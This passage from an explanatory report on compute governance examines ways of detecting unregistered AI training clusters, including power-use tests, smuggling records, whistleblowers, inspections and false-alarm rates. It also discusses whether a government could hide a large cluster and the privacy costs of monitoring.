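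Even the best-hidden runs triggered the test at several times the 1 percent false-alarm rate, so longer observation helps. Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, a site with no training would trigger about three alarms by chance, while a hidden run that triggered the test 4 percent of the time would produce about 12. Chance would rarely explain that difference if the errors in one period are unrelated to those in the next. The researchers' own counting rule produced two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training. But someone has to measure the building's power first, so the method is better for checking sites already under suspicion than for finding new ones.

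### Money, witnesses and inspections

Investigators have used financial and trade records to follow chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership files. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain only about 440 chips. These records can therefore reveal diverted chips, but C4ADS has documented only a tiny part of the trade that Epoch AI estimates.

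Banks could extend this search if regulators told them what to look for, such as a new company with no staff that pays for thousands of servers. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes adapting anti-money-laundering work to this search by combining scattered records. BIS, the US agency that also collects chemical declarations, has published guidance to help companies recognise schemes for diverting AI chips.

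Witnesses can report a cluster even when its cooling is hidden and its paperwork is false or missing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that whistleblowers could be effective even if a developer split its work between fairly small clusters. People need a safe way to report, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones.

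A hidden cluster is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent, but if only 10 know, it is about 10 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and in a country that imprisons informants the true figure could be close to zero. Colleagues also influence one another, so a loyal team may stay silent however large it is.

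Short-notice inspections can settle suspicions raised by other evidence. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design plans. At a data center, the same check could reveal a hidden room. Private inspections already happen, but an inspector who looks only at whether the equipment works won't necessarily check whether the customer is allowed to have it. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, one broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, meant to ensure that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists the broker's chips among those allegedly smuggled.

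An international inspectorate would need a treaty, as the OPCW does for challenge inspections. For comparison, nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). That is a target, not a measured success rate, and the IAEA has had decades to build its safeguards system.

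### Why most alarms would be false

Even a test that met the nuclear target would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose a country has 5,000 large power users, of which 50 run unregistered clusters. A test based on power use catches 90 percent of the clusters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other users. It flags 45 clusters and about 248 innocent sites. Only about 15 percent of the flags are correct, because innocent sites outnumber the clusters by 99 to 1.

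Now suppose officials check the flagged sites against a second source, such as server makers' delivery records, which has the same error rates.

| Rule for opening an investigation | Clusters flagged, of 50 | Other sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power test flags the site | 45 | 248 | 15% |
| Both sources flag it | About 41 | About 12 | 77% |
| Either source flags it | About 50 | 483 | 9% |

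If each investigation takes eight hours, requiring both sources cuts the work from about 2,340 hours to about 420, but officials then miss nine or ten clusters instead of five.

The improvement depends on the two sources being independent, meaning that an innocent site flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent sites to be flagged by the second. Delivery records probably come close, because a cryptocurrency mine has a steady electrical load but doesn't buy AI servers. A heat image would be a poor second source, since the mine is also hot. If the second source wrongly flagged half of the first test's false alarms, 124 innocent sites would remain and only a quarter of the flags would be correct.

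Deliberate concealment makes all these figures worse. Operators who hide are likely to be rarer than those who forget. With 5 clusters among the 5,000 users instead of 50, fewer than 2 percent of the power test's flags would be right. Two independent sources would raise this to about 24 percent, and three to about 85 percent. Operators who hide also try to avoid being caught, so the 90 percent detection rate is optimistic. The same false company name might defeat both the delivery and bank records, which would then count as little more than one source.

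### Whether a large cluster can stay hidden

There is a good physical argument that the largest clusters can't be hidden. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large-scale AI development needs so much equipment that it is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

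The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A imagines an agreement between the United States and China to control AI. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down about 98.5 percent of existing chips under the plan. The group estimates more precisely, in a passage quoted in the discussion of its post *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent range assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both governments carry out their plans competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

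A small percentage of the world's AI computing power can still make a large cluster. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that total, 0.1 percent is 22,000 and 1.4 percent is about 308,000, which is enough for six clusters at the executive order's threshold. The total has grown since then, so the same percentages would now amount to more hidden computing power.

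Unlike a company, a government can punish people who talk, and it can build its own power supply away from the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already generate up to a few hundred megawatts. A private company hiding 100,000 chips would have to keep the secret from its suppliers, its staff and a government with search powers, which seems unlikely to work for long.

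More efficient chips will help both kinds of operator hide their clusters. Scher and Thiergart report that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. A cluster built with Nvidia's GB200 chips needs 52 to 61 megawatts to reach the executive order's threshold. If the trend continues, a cluster built with chips that appear about four years later would reach the same threshold with less than 10 megawatts, the level at which Clymer's satellite test began to fail.

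Splitting a cluster between many buildings makes each one harder to detect, but it also slows the exchange of data between chips. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models. However, that run was a public project and doesn't show what a well-funded government could achieve with a few large sites and fast private links.

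Imperfect detection may be enough to deter some operators. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows an idea from cryptography, in which a cheat who wants to stay hidden will hold back if the expected loss from discovery is high enough. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about Plan A. It gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader objected that China might gain from the agreement anyway, because it would slow the United States, and so might run a covert project as a cheap extra chance of winning. The objection has some force, since deterrence depends on what the cheat stands to lose, and a government may expect milder consequences than a company whose directors could go to prison.

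### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Critics of Plan A called its chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors, and most other people hardly notice. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover ordinary laptops or phones. He adds that in January 2026 the US government began requiring some chip sellers to check their customers' identities.

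He concedes some drawbacks. He writes that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of government regulation. The underlying estimates differed. He estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, and a chip expert he consulted estimated one from the 20th to the 95th. Plan A might also tax consumer hardware and would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download. A simple register of clusters would need neither the tax nor the ban.

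The comparison with medicines is more convincing for registration than for the search for people who evade it. As Alexander observes, the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. Some proposals for finding secret AI projects are also intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses sting operations and lie detectors, and some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where researchers work. These methods affect people who own no chips. A regulator could enforce a registration rule without them, and could ask a court for a warrant before entering a building.

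Electricity records raise fewer privacy concerns if the law covers only accounts above, say, 1 megawatt, because that excludes households. Some businesses would still come under suspicion by mistake. In the screening example, officials would investigate 248 innocent sites if they relied on the power test alone, but about 12 if they waited for a second source. Waiting would therefore be less intrusive, though officials would have to look through more records.

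Trade secrets are harder to protect. Detailed power measurements could show a competitor when a company is training a model, and a list of chip locations would interest thieves and foreign spies. A monitoring device could keep the measurements on site and report only whether it had detected training. Inspectors could check serial numbers without seeing the models or data. Companies would still have to trust the people who built the device and hold the list. Such trust is scarcer across borders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that warrants and inspections would probably have to be international, to prevent both lax national policing and overreach by foreign authorities. Koopmanschap and Barten left legal and commercial disputes out of their analysis, but warn that these disputes may limit a search before the technology does.
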